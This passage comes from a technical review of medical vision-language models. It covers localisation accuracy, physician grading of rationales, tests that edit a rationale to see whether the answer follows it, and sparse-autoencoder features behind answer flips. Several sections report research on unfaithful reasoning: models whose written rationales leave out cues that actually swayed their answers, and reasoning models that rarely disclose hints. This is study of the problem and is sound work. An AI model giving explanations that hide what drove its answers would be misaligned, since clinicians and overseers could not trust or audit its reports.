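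A box is a natural way to mark a small finding, but models rarely place it accurately. When asked to locate structures in SLAKE images, GPT-5.5 had a mean IoU of 0.44 for the largest quarter of targets and 0.06 for the smallest. Its overall mean of 0.24 was the highest among the existing models that Chen and colleagues tested, while MedGemma's 0.05 was below the 0.10 obtained by always marking the centre of the image. Some errors were more dangerous than these averages suggest. When the request named a side of the body, GPT-5.1 put 42 of 56 boxes on the wrong side, while GPT-5.5 put none on the wrong side.

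Training on expert boxes improves such scores, but drawing the boxes takes experts a long time. Le-Duc and colleagues estimate that S-Chain took 2,100 hours of expert work, with 1,500 spent on translation and 600 on annotating the scans. The 600 hours looks too low, because at their own rate of five minutes per slice, a single doctor would need 1,000 hours to annotate 12,000 slices, before anyone checked the result. The dataset covers only one disease, one type of scan and 64 patients. Chen and colleagues needed only 1,391 examples with correct boxes to teach a model to locate organs, but those boxes already existed in SLAKE, and an organ is far easier to outline than the thin rim of air in a small pneumothorax.

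## Testing whether a written rationale is correct and whether it drives the answer

Doctors can check whether a rationale is medically correct by comparing it with the image, and a box or mask on the image helps them do this. The box or mask doesn't show whether the answer depended on the rationale. To test that, someone has to change the rationale and see whether the answer changes too.

### Correct answers with flawed reasons

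The best-known study of whether rationales are correct tested GPT-4V, which is now several generations old. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, graded the three parts with access to the official explanation.

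GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without reference material. But 35.5% of its correct answers, about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one part of the rationale. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis, but its rationale did not identify two skin lesions, shown from different angles, as coming from the same disease.

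These rates depend on the graders. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When a second physician graded 34 of the questions, agreement on the image descriptions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, so the weaker graders may have missed some.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists rate replies to 94 questions from the 2025 examination without knowing which model had written them. One rating, from 1 to 5, covered only how well the reply identified and described the image findings.

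| Model | Correct answers | Findings rated 2.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 of 94 | 13 of 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 of 94 | 27 of 94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 of 94 | 34 of 94 |

GPT-5.1 gave only 19 wrong answers, so at least 15 of its 75 correct answers came with a poor description. The same calculation gives at least eight for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least two for Gemini 3 Pro. Across these three models and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most common fault was describing a lesion that was not in the image, which accounted for 47 of the 109 low ratings.

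One question showed a pregnant woman whose left ovary had a cyst with a nodule that looked like cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign type of cyst. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the right. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably harmless.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had two radiologists score the reasoning of five systems on 198 image questions. The systems almost always named the type of scan and the part of the body correctly. Gemini 3 Pro identified the abnormality in 88.4% of its replies and GPT-5.2 in 76.8%. GPT-5.2 gave the correct location in 89.9% of its replies, so at least 13% of them located the abnormality without identifying it. A doctor could still use such a reply to find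 the right area, but would be looking for the wrong thing there.

Some parts of a rationale fail more often than others. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5's reasoning on a postgraduate orthopaedic examination was usually good when its answer was correct, but that it invented or misrepresented a third of its references. On the much harder cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), where GPT-5 scored 30% and board-certified radiologists scored 83%, the errors included summaries that contradicted the findings.

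A highly rated description may not come from the image. Miki and colleagues point out that a model can infer a description from the question and be right by luck. GPT-5.1 answered 73 of the 94 questions correctly without images and 75 with them. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained also wrote some explanations that were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

### What word overlap and model judges miss

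Physicians' time is expensive, so many benchmarks score rationales automatically. ROUGE, a common family of scores, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) uses it to score descriptions of findings in its benchmark, MedThinkVQA. A simpler measure applies intersection over union, the usual score for bounding boxes, to the distinct words in two texts.

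Word overlap can score a dangerously wrong rationale higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference is "A thin pleural line is visible at the right apex". Changing "right" to "left" puts the pneumothorax in the wrong lung, but the two sentences still share 9 of 11 distinct words, an overlap of 0.82. "Air has collected outside the right lung" agrees with the reference but shares only 2 of 15 distinct words with it, an overlap of 0.13.

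The same happens with real rationales. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, edited the rationales of two medical models, mostly to make them imply a different answer. The edited rationales still overlapped with the originals by an average of 0.76 for one model and 0.86 for the other.

A language model used as a judge can recognise that two differently worded sentences agree. Yao and colleagues scored models' explanations with ROUGE and with rubrics applied by human and model judges, and split the explanations into steps to locate the errors. Of 202 labelled steps, 44 contained an error, and about three-quarters of those involved misreading the images. A judge given only text can catch such an error if it contradicts the expert's account, but cannot check whether a detail the expert left out is visible in the image.

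Giving the judge the image helps only if the judge can interpret it correctly. Jin and colleagues found that physicians who did worse on the questions noticed fewer flaws in the rationales, and a model judge with the same weaknesses as the model it grades would probably miss flaws too. Even a judge that assessed correctness perfectly could not tell whether the rationale influenced the answer.

### Editing a language model's reasoning

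Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that most later work builds on. They had text-only models write out their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with rows of dots or inserted a mistake, and asked for the answer again.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then used another model to change 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The first model continued from the altered reasoning, got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning.

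How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra problems but fewer than 10% of school science questions. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so its benefit did not come from hidden signals in the phrasing. Nor did it come from the extra computation alone, because replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often reach the answer without the reasoning. Many medical VQA questions need only one or two steps, so they may resemble the science questions more than the algebra.

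If editing the reasoning does not change the answer, the model was probably not relying on the edited text. If the answer does change, the reasoning may still be unfaithful in other ways. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of how the model reached its answers. They also noticed that the last steps of the reasoning almost always state the final answer, so a model that answers D after "the correct answer is D" may only be copying.

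*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) changes the model instead of the text. It adjusts the parameters to erase the content of one reasoning step from the model, then checks whether the prediction changes. People did not find the steps that most affected the prediction to be plausible reasons, so the sentence a doctor finds most convincing in a rationale may have had little influence on the answer.

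### Changing one clinical detail

Bhowal and Mahanta's CoT-Mediate test applies this kind of editing to medical VLMs. They tested LLaVA-Med v1.5 (7B parameters) and MedGemma (4B) on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each. Their main results come from the closed questions, 515 for LLaVA-Med and 521 for MedGemma.

Suppose the model receives the X-ray of the patient with the chest drain and the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" It writes "A thin pleural line is visible at the right apex" and answers "yes". GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail in the rationale, either the diagnosis or a finding's presence, side, size, severity, location or density. Here it might write "No pleural line is visible at the right apex". It also records the answer a reader would give from the edited text alone, in this case "no".

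The model then gets the same X-ray and question, along with the edited text. Answering "no" counts as following the edit, answering "yes" counts as ignoring it, and any other reply counts as neither. Fixing the implied answer in advance makes the test stricter, because a random change of answer counts as following the edit only if it matches that answer.

The score is the share of eligible edits that the model follows:

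$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{edits followed}}{\text{edits whose implied answer differs from the model's answer}}$$

For this purpose, the model's answer is the one it gives when the software supplies the model's original rationale in the same way. Moving the line from the right apex to the left would not be an eligible edit here, because both versions imply a pneumothorax, but it would be eligible if the question were "Is there a pneumothorax on the right?"

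Bhowal and Mahanta gave the model each edited text in two ways. In one, they put it in the prompt as "Evidence" and instructed the model to base its answer only on that evidence. In the other, they inserted it into the model's reply, between the markers that enclose its reasoning, so that it replaced the model's own reasoning and the model wrote only the answer.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
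| Average length of rationale | 10.7 words | 29.5 words |
| Followed the edit, given as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Followed the edit, given as its own text | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Ignored the edit, given as evidence | 63.7% | 44.1% |
| Ignored the edit, given as its own text | 23.8% | 38.4% |
| Changed its answer after rewording, given as evidence | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Changed its answer after rewording, given as its own text | 3.3% | 0.5% |

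For the last two rows, GPT-4o-mini reworded the rationales without changing any clinical facts. These rates are a baseline for how often the answer changes when only the wording does. Edits to the clinical content changed answers far more often, so the models responded to that content.

Hardly any replies counted as neither. When the edit was presented as evidence, LLaVA-Med gave 14 such replies, 13 of them to questions that the yes-or-no scoring could not handle, such as whether an abnormality was bright or dark.

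Whether LLaVA-Med appears to depend on its rationale therefore varies with how the text is supplied. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that the evidence condition gives only a lower bound on how much a model uses its reasoning. However, the evidence prompt also told the model to rely only on the text, while the other condition kept the original instruction to reason only from the image, so the difference of about 40 points can't all be attributed to the position of the text.

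The edits may also have changed more than a single detail. The software accepted an edit only if its word overlap with the original was below 0.75, and after three failed attempts it kept the least similar version. Changing one word of a ten-word rationale gives an overlap of about 0.82, so GPT-4o-mini had to make bigger changes to meet the threshold. The average overlaps of 0.76 and 0.86 show that the software often kept edits that didn't meet it.

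### Following the text may only be copying it

A ten-word rationale has little room for reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta give an example from LLaVA-Med: "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, this sentence only restates the answer. If someone changes it to "the heart is not enlarged" and the model then answers "no", the model has only stayed consistent with the edited text.

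The results for different kinds of edit fit this explanation. Both models followed edits most often when the edit changed whether a finding was present, which usually reverses a yes-or-no answer directly. When the edit was in the model's own text, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of these edits and MedGemma followed 74.3%. For all other edits combined, the rates were about 55% and 52%. The models may have done some inference in those cases, but the score doesn't distinguish inference from copying. Tests on longer rationales that never state the conclusion would separate the two better.

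Edits that swapped left and right had much less effect. When the edit was in the model's own text, LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match in 5 of 29 cases and MedGemma's in 18 of 38. When the edit was given as evidence, the counts were 1 and 10. If MedGemma's rationale places a pneumothorax on the left, a doctor cannot assume that its answer will give the same side. The samples are small, and no radiologist checked GPT-4o-mini's labels for what each edit implied, so some of the failures may be labelling errors.

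LLaVA-Med also replied in ordinary prose instead of writing its rationales in the requested format. The software separated the answer from the justification, then put the edited justification between markers that the model had not used. In replies where the answer came first, the justification could not have produced it, as in the answer-first version of MedThink.

Editing a model's rationale could overturn its answer, but this does not show that the model needed the original rationale. Bhowal and Mahanta compared the answers the models gave from the image alone with those they gave when the prompt included their own unedited rationale. Among eligible questions, the answers differed in only 10.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 18.0% for MedGemma, so the unedited rationale usually made no difference to the answer.

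MedGemma's rationale may have left out part of what produced its answer. The model answered 80.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly when it wrote its own reasoning, but only 71.8% when the prompt returned that same reasoning as evidence. Accuracy should not have fallen if the text contained everything that mattered, although the new instructions may have caused some of the drop.

### Whether the rationale came from the image

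A written rationale can explain an answer about an X-ray only if the X-ray influenced the rationale and the rationale influenced the answer. CoT-Mediate tests the second link. In the drain example, the model might detect the drain, write "A thin pleural line is visible" because those words often go with drains, and then answer "yes" because of that sentence. Its answer would change when the rationale was edited, so it would get full credit even though the lung edge had not influenced the answer.

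LLaVA-Med may follow its own text closely while making almost no use of the image. It had the highest following rate in the table, 73.5%, but in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues it answered "yes" to every question about a chest X-ray, whichever patient's image it received. The two teams used different prompts and different converted copies of the model, so their results may not be fully comparable.

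An answer that stays the same after an edit is also ambiguous. Suppose the edited text denies the lung edge, but the model checks the X-ray, finds the edge and correctly answers "yes" again. CoT-Mediate counts this as ignoring the rationale, though a doctor would want the model to rely on the X-ray here. MedGemma seems to have done so at times. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a grey square, the share of answers that changed after an edit rose from 55.9% to 68.3%, so the real image had been keeping some answers from changing. For LLaVA-Med, the share rose by only 2.4 points.

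Resistance of this kind was limited. With its original rationale as evidence, MedGemma answered 374 questions correctly. Edited evidence made 172 of those answers wrong and corrected 46 that had been wrong. Accuracy fell to 47.6%, below what guessing would give on evenly split questions.

Bhowal and Mahanta's results are too limited to support their suggestion that a model with a high score can carry "clinical accountability" because someone who reads its reasoning is reading what produced the answer. They tested two small models on one dataset and never changed the image while a model was writing its rationale. A fuller test would swap in another patient's X-ray before the model writes, to see whether the rationale changes. It would then keep the rationale fixed and swap the X-ray again. If the answer then changed, the image would have influenced it in a way that does not appear in the rationale.

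### The stated source of the text

Bhowal and Mahanta also presented the same edited texts under four labels, without the instruction to rely on the evidence. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

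MedGemma followed the text slightly more often when it was labelled as a senior radiologist's than when it was labelled as a student's. The difference of 3.6 points is unlikely to be chance, since 15 answers changed only under the radiologist's label and one only under the student's. LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between these two labels, but followed the text much less often when it was labelled as the model's own. Bhowal and Mahanta describe this as a form of self-checking, but it may only be a response to unfamiliar wording, because LLaVA-Med switched to the edited answer in 73.5% of cases when the same text was placed in its reply, compared with 16.0% when the text was only labelled as its own.

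Removing the instruction to rely only on the evidence lowered MedGemma's share of changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9%, so the instruction accounted for about a sixth of its changes in that condition. LLaVA-Med's share rose slightly, from 36.3% to 38.0%, which could be chance.

Each of these texts contained a deliberately inserted error, and MedGemma adopted it more than 40% of the time under every label. If a hospital adds referral notes or earlier reports to the prompt, a mistake in them is likely to affect the answers, even when the X-ray contradicts it.

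### Whether models name what swayed them

Another kind of test gives the model a hint about the answer and checks whether its reasoning mentions it. If the model switches to the suggested answer but leaves the hint out of its reasoning, the reasoning is missing something that influenced the answer. Anthropic used this method on text models, following a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues.

Text models often fail this test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning lowered measured faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Medical models such as MedVLM-R1 learn from rewards for the answer and the format, so their rationales may also be unfaithful, but these results come from text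 models.

Bhowal and Mahanta describe a chest X-ray experiment in which Moll and colleagues added a false radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box on the image to the models' input. The written cues changed the models' explanations more than the visual ones did, and the models' accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of their explanations.

A model may mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this on non-medical images, including drawings of coloured shapes. They added marks endorsing a wrong option to 50 drawings that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly. The model then chose that option for 44 of the 50, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong option, errors rose to 49, even though the explanations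 mentioned a cue in 43 of those cases.

Most of that disclosure concerned the written hint. Of the explanations for the 49 wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. The model would score highly if any mention of a cue counted, even though 41 of the 49 explanations left out the marks. Rahimiakbar and colleagues cannot tell whether the model failed to detect the marks or detected them and did not report them.

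Asking the model to be more open did not reliably reduce its errors. When the prompt asked it to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, the silent errors on 40 of the drawings fell from six to none, but the model still chose the wrong option for 39. On photographs with recoloured objects, the error rate was 95.4% with the same request and 83.1% without it. Telling the model that the written suggestion came from an earlier annotator and might be incorrect also made it mention the suggestion more often, but did not reduce its errors.

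The newer Qwen3.5-9B resisted the cues better but showed a similar pattern. It chose the wrong option for 8 of 48 drawings with the marks alone and for 24 when the written hint was added, and it acknowledged a cue in all 24. On the drawings, adding the hint led three of the four models to make more errors overall but fewer silent errors, meaning those where the model acknowledged no cue. On the photographs, silent errors increased along with the total.

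A language model decided whether each explanation named a cue. Two people checked a sample, and the model matched their settled labels in 54 of 55 cases for visual cues and all 58 for written ones. This is much stronger evidence than there is that models can judge medical correctness, probably because finding a mention in a text requires no skill at reading the image.

The marks were artificial, and a written hint is easier to mention than a mark, so these rates may not carry over directly to X-rays. But medical images also contain visual cues. If the patient with the drain also had a referral note mentioning a suspected pneumothorax, the model's rationale might cite the note and omit the drain, even if both influenced the answer. A doctor would then know to discount the note but would have no reason to suspect that the drain had affected the answer.

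## Finding the internal features behind an answer

A rationale may omit a chest drain even if the drain produced the answer, so some researchers look for the cause in the model's internal activity. At every layer, MedGemma-4B represents each position in its input as a vector of 2,560 numbers, which is hard to interpret because a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a drain or an enlarged heart.

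### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and turns it into a much longer vector $f$ that is almost entirely zeros. It then rebuilds the original from $f$:

$$f = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\,w_i$$

The autoencoder learns $W$, $b$, $c$ and the vectors $w_i$ in training. The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The number $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. A common training loss is

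$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without the second term, the network could use thousands of features at once, and none would have to be interpretable.

Suppose $x$ is (2, 1, 3), feature 1 has the direction (1, 0, 1) and feature 2 has the direction (0, 1, 1). If their activities are 2 and 1, and $c$ and all other activities are zero, the sum equals $x$. Subtracting feature 1's contribution, (2, 0, 2), leaves (0, 1, 1).

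There are several variants. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, kept only the strongest activities, 256 per vector on average, instead of penalising their number. Their loss also required smaller groups of features to reconstruct the vector on their own:

$$L = \sum_j \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j}\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

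Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features, and the last term brings features that are never active back into use. The nesting should stop one concept from splitting across several features.

An autoencoder that reconstructs an encoder's vectors well has not necessarily found meaningful features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the vectors that image encoders produced from 909,873 CT and MRI images. One encoder had random weights, yet its autoencoders still captured up to 91.5% of the variation in its vectors, compared with 94.1% for the trained version. But the random encoder's features were poor at identifying anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.651, compared with about 0.82 for the trained encoder's features.

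### How researchers name and test a feature

The autoencoder numbers its features but does not name them. Bouzid and colleagues showed GPT-4o 50 text samples for each feature, half in which the feature was strongly active and half in which it was inactive, and asked for a short description of the pattern. GPT-4o then received the description and up to 200 new samples, and predicted where the feature would be active. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that were predicted):

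$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Guessing at random on evenly split samples gives an F1 of 0.5. Predicting "active" for every sample gives 0.67, because precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. A vague description that fits almost any report can therefore score well above 0.5.

A name only describes when a feature is active. To find out whether the feature affects the answer, a researcher changes its activity and runs the remaining layers:

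$$x' = x + a\,w_i$$

Setting $a = -f_i$ removes the feature, and a positive $a$ amplifies it. If feature 1 in the example stood for the drain and removing it changed "yes" to "no", the answer would have depended on that feature. Researchers call such changes steering when they use them to control what a model writes.

### Answers that change with the wording

*PSF-Med*, by the researchers who ran the heatmap audit, is the most detailed study of this kind in medical VQA. It began with the finding that models can change their answer when a question about the same image is reworded. For example, a model might answer "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The researchers call this a flip.

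Their benchmark has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and 92,856 paraphrases of those questions. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged would have the same answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs.

The headline range of 3% to 37% is the share of paraphrases that changed the answer on the American images, from 3.3% for a fully fine-tuned MedGemma to 36.8% for the older model RadFM. Other figures in the paper give the share of questions for which any paraphrase changed the answer, which is higher. For example, if each of four paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, 18.5% of questions would be counted as flipped.

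| MedGemma-4B on the American images | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases, final benchmark | 6.7% |
| Paraphrases, separate check | 4.8% |
| Questions, used to test the feature removal below | 15.6% |
| Questions about whether a finding is present | 18.2% |

The researchers then compared how often each model flipped its answers with how much it relied on the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% and kept 85.0% of its answers when a blank image replaced the X-ray. MedGemma-4B flipped twice as often but kept only 66.4%. Substituting another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's. The model that flipped less often therefore seemed to rely less on the image.

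Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off, and the third, CheXagent, does not fit the pattern. It flipped most often, on 28.1% of questions, but kept 71.2% of its answers without the image, more than MedGemma-4B. The comparison also used 2,499 questions, while the final benchmark has only 956 of this type from the American images. In the final benchmark as a whole, MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 6.7% of paraphrases for those images, compared with 10.6% for MedGemma-27B. It is safer to conclude that a low flip rate does not show that a model uses the image, since a model that answers "yes" to every question, as LLaVA-Med did in the image-swap audit, would never flip.

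### Feature 3818

To find out what changed inside MedGemma-4B, the researchers collected 158 pairs of questions for which the model's answer flipped. In each pair, the questions were very similar according to a medical language model, and both answers were unambiguous. The researchers used an autoencoder at layer 17 of 34 to compare the features at the last position of each question. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, about 77 of which are active at a time. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest changes.

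They then subtracted the change in this feature from the activity for the paraphrase and measured how far the answer moved back. The yes–no margin $m$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{paraphrase}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{paraphrase}}}$$

In one case, the model answered "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) with a confident "yes" (margin 8.75), but "Is pleural fluid present?" with a weak "no" (margin −0.625). The feature's activity was 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. Subtracting this difference for the second question raised its margin to 2.0, which restored the "yes" and recovered 28% of the gap between the two margins (2.625 / 9.375).

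Across all 158 cases, the average recovery was 44.8%. The original answer returned in 23 cases (15%), and recovery was below 25% in 43 cases. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to many flips, but it is rarely the whole cause. The selected pairs may also include some that a doctor would not treat as equivalent. In the printed examples, "collapsed lung" stands for pneumothorax and "lung collapse" for atelectasis, and a model could reasonably confuse the two.

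### Two labels for the same feature

*PSF-Med* describes feature 3818 as responding to formal language. Its activity ranged from 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of...?" and from 0 to 50 for "Does this show...?". Under this interpretation, formal wording makes the model more cautious and so more likely to answer "no".

The same researchers describe the feature differently in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). The feature's activity was 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and 0 for "Can you exclude pneumothorax?". They conclude that it separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, and they reject a simple split between formal and casual wording. They tested only 16 prompts on one X-ray.

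Neither label fits the pleural effusion case. "Is there pleural effusion?" is a formal question about presence, so the feature should be highly active under either label, but its activity was zero. One of the printed flips also contradicts the account in *PSF-Med*, since the casual question about atelectasis got a "no" and the more formal one got a "yes". The removal experiment could still be sound, because it depends on the feature's number and not its name. But an auditor who read "formal language" in a report on the model would be relying on a label that the feature's discoverers have contradicted.

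### The base model

The papers also differ on which model MedGemma-4B is built on. This matters because an autoencoder works only on activity similar to the activity it was trained on. *PSF-Med* and *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) both name Gemma 2. The developer's *MedGemma Technical Report* names Gemma 3, which should settle the question.

The confusion probably comes from the name of the autoencoder collection, Gemma Scope 2. The "2" refers to the second edition of the tools, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the collection as made for Gemma 3. *PSF-Med* therefore seems to have used a suitable autoencoder but described it wrongly.

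The autoencoder was built for the general model but applied to a medical one. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested it on 100 medical and 100 general text prompts, and it reconstructed about 99.7% of the variation in the model's activity on both sets. They did not test it on activity at the image positions, and Wesp and colleagues' results with a random encoder show that good reconstruction guarantees little.

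### Removing the feature from every question

*PSF-Med* also sets feature 3818 to zero for every input, which it calls clamping. The flip rates in this table are the share of questions with at least one changed answer.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Answers kept with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
| Feature 3818 clamped | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Question rewritten to a template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% |
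| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

Clamping feature 3818 cut flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The model also relied slightly more on the image, so it did not become more consistent by ignoring the image. On the Spanish images, flips fell by 20%, from 42.4% to 33.8%. In a strong control, clamping another feature with similar average activity hardly changed anything. But clamping any one of four other features also cut flips by at least 18%.

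Rewriting the questions needs no access to the model's internals. Software turns each question into "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before sending it to the model. Two paraphrases that become the same sentence must get the same answer, since the researchers turned off random sampling. The remaining flips, on 12.4% of questions, must come mostly from wordings that the software failed to recognise or converted differently. Its dictionary covered only 14 findings and their synonyms. A better dictionary might remove more flips than clamping does, and a hospital could write one itself.

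Sadanandan and Behzadan also fine-tuned MedGemma to answer paraphrases consistently. They chose layers 15 to 19 because of feature 3818, but fine-tuning layers 0 to 10 stabilized the margins more.

### Features of a report-writing model

Bouzid and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. The model does not answer questions, so their results apply to medical VQA only by analogy. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2's middle layer and tried to name nearly all of them. Most earlier studies had reported on only a selection of features.

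Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had descriptions with an F1 above 0.75. Another 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.5. The successful descriptions covered surgical clips, a raised diaphragm and the position of tubes. Some of the most frequently active features had poor descriptions, including one active in 99.3% of samples whose description scored 0.40. The researchers also accidentally reversed the order of the nested groups in training, which they think made the features slightly less interpretable.

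One description, with an F1 of 0.86, was "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment". An auditor checking for a link between drains and pneumothorax would need to know whether this feature responds to a drain in the image, and the description does not show that. GPT-4o named the features from text alone, and the researchers kept only the last of the 1,369 positions for each image. The feature may respond to the words "chest tube" in a referral note or report.

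To steer the model, they chose 67 promising features and added each one's direction, multiplied by 10, at every position. GPT-4o judged whether the report changed in the intended way and whether anything else changed. For the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended without other changes. About 35% of reports did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. When they amplified a feature described as notifying a doctor by telephone, "No pneumothorax" in a report became a description of a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung.

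These failures mean that a good description of a feature is weak evidence about its effect on the output. The descriptions may still be accurate, because adding the same vector at every position is a crude method, and a feature that responds to a concept in the input may not control what the model writes.

### Choosing features by their effect

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (May 2026), Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features based on the effect of removing them. They tested three models, RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, again on report writing rather than question answering. They removed about 500 features per layer, one at a time, while the model wrote 100 reports, and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic scorer. Features whose removal reduced errors went on a list to suppress, and those whose removal increased errors went on a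 list to boost.

When the model wrote new reports, they set the suppressed features to zero and doubled the boosted ones, turning $f$ into $f'$. They then added only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\big(\hat{x}(f') - \hat{x}(f)\big)$$

The autoencoder's reconstruction error appears in both terms and cancels out, so the edit does not damage the rest of the vector.

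GREEN scores rose in all three models, from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad, and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne, but the detailed results for RadVLM on 3,314 test reports are less encouraging.

| Significant errors, RadVLM | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
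| All types, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The method is meant to reduce hallucination, but the steered model's reports contained 21% more invented findings and 635 more errors in total. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues explain that a recovered finding raises the GREEN score more than an invented one lowers it. They describe the change as a shift towards more complete reports. A doctor who has to check each invented finding may not see it as an improvement. On a second dataset, total errors fell by 713, so the trade-off varies with the images.

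The roles assigned to individual features also need caution. At layer 24, removing 494 of the 500 tested features increased false findings, which looks more like general damage from disturbing the layer than 494 separate controls. The features to boost had similar effects in all three models, but the features to suppress differed more, so an auditor could not reuse one model's list of features to suppress for another.

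### What an auditor could do with the features

The 45% recovery for feature 3818 is a share of the difference in the model's output between two wordings, averaged over cases that the researchers selected because the answer flipped. It does not measure how much of an answer the feature explains. For "Is there pleural effusion?", the feature was inactive, so it contributed nothing to the model's confident "yes". The experiment explains part of why the second wording got a different answer, but not what in the X-ray led to the first answer.

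A full account of one answer would also have to cover the other active features. If only 1.8% of MedGemma's features had good descriptions, as in MAIRA-2, one or two of the 77 features active at a position would be well described. This is a rough estimate, since the models differ and some features are active far more often than others.

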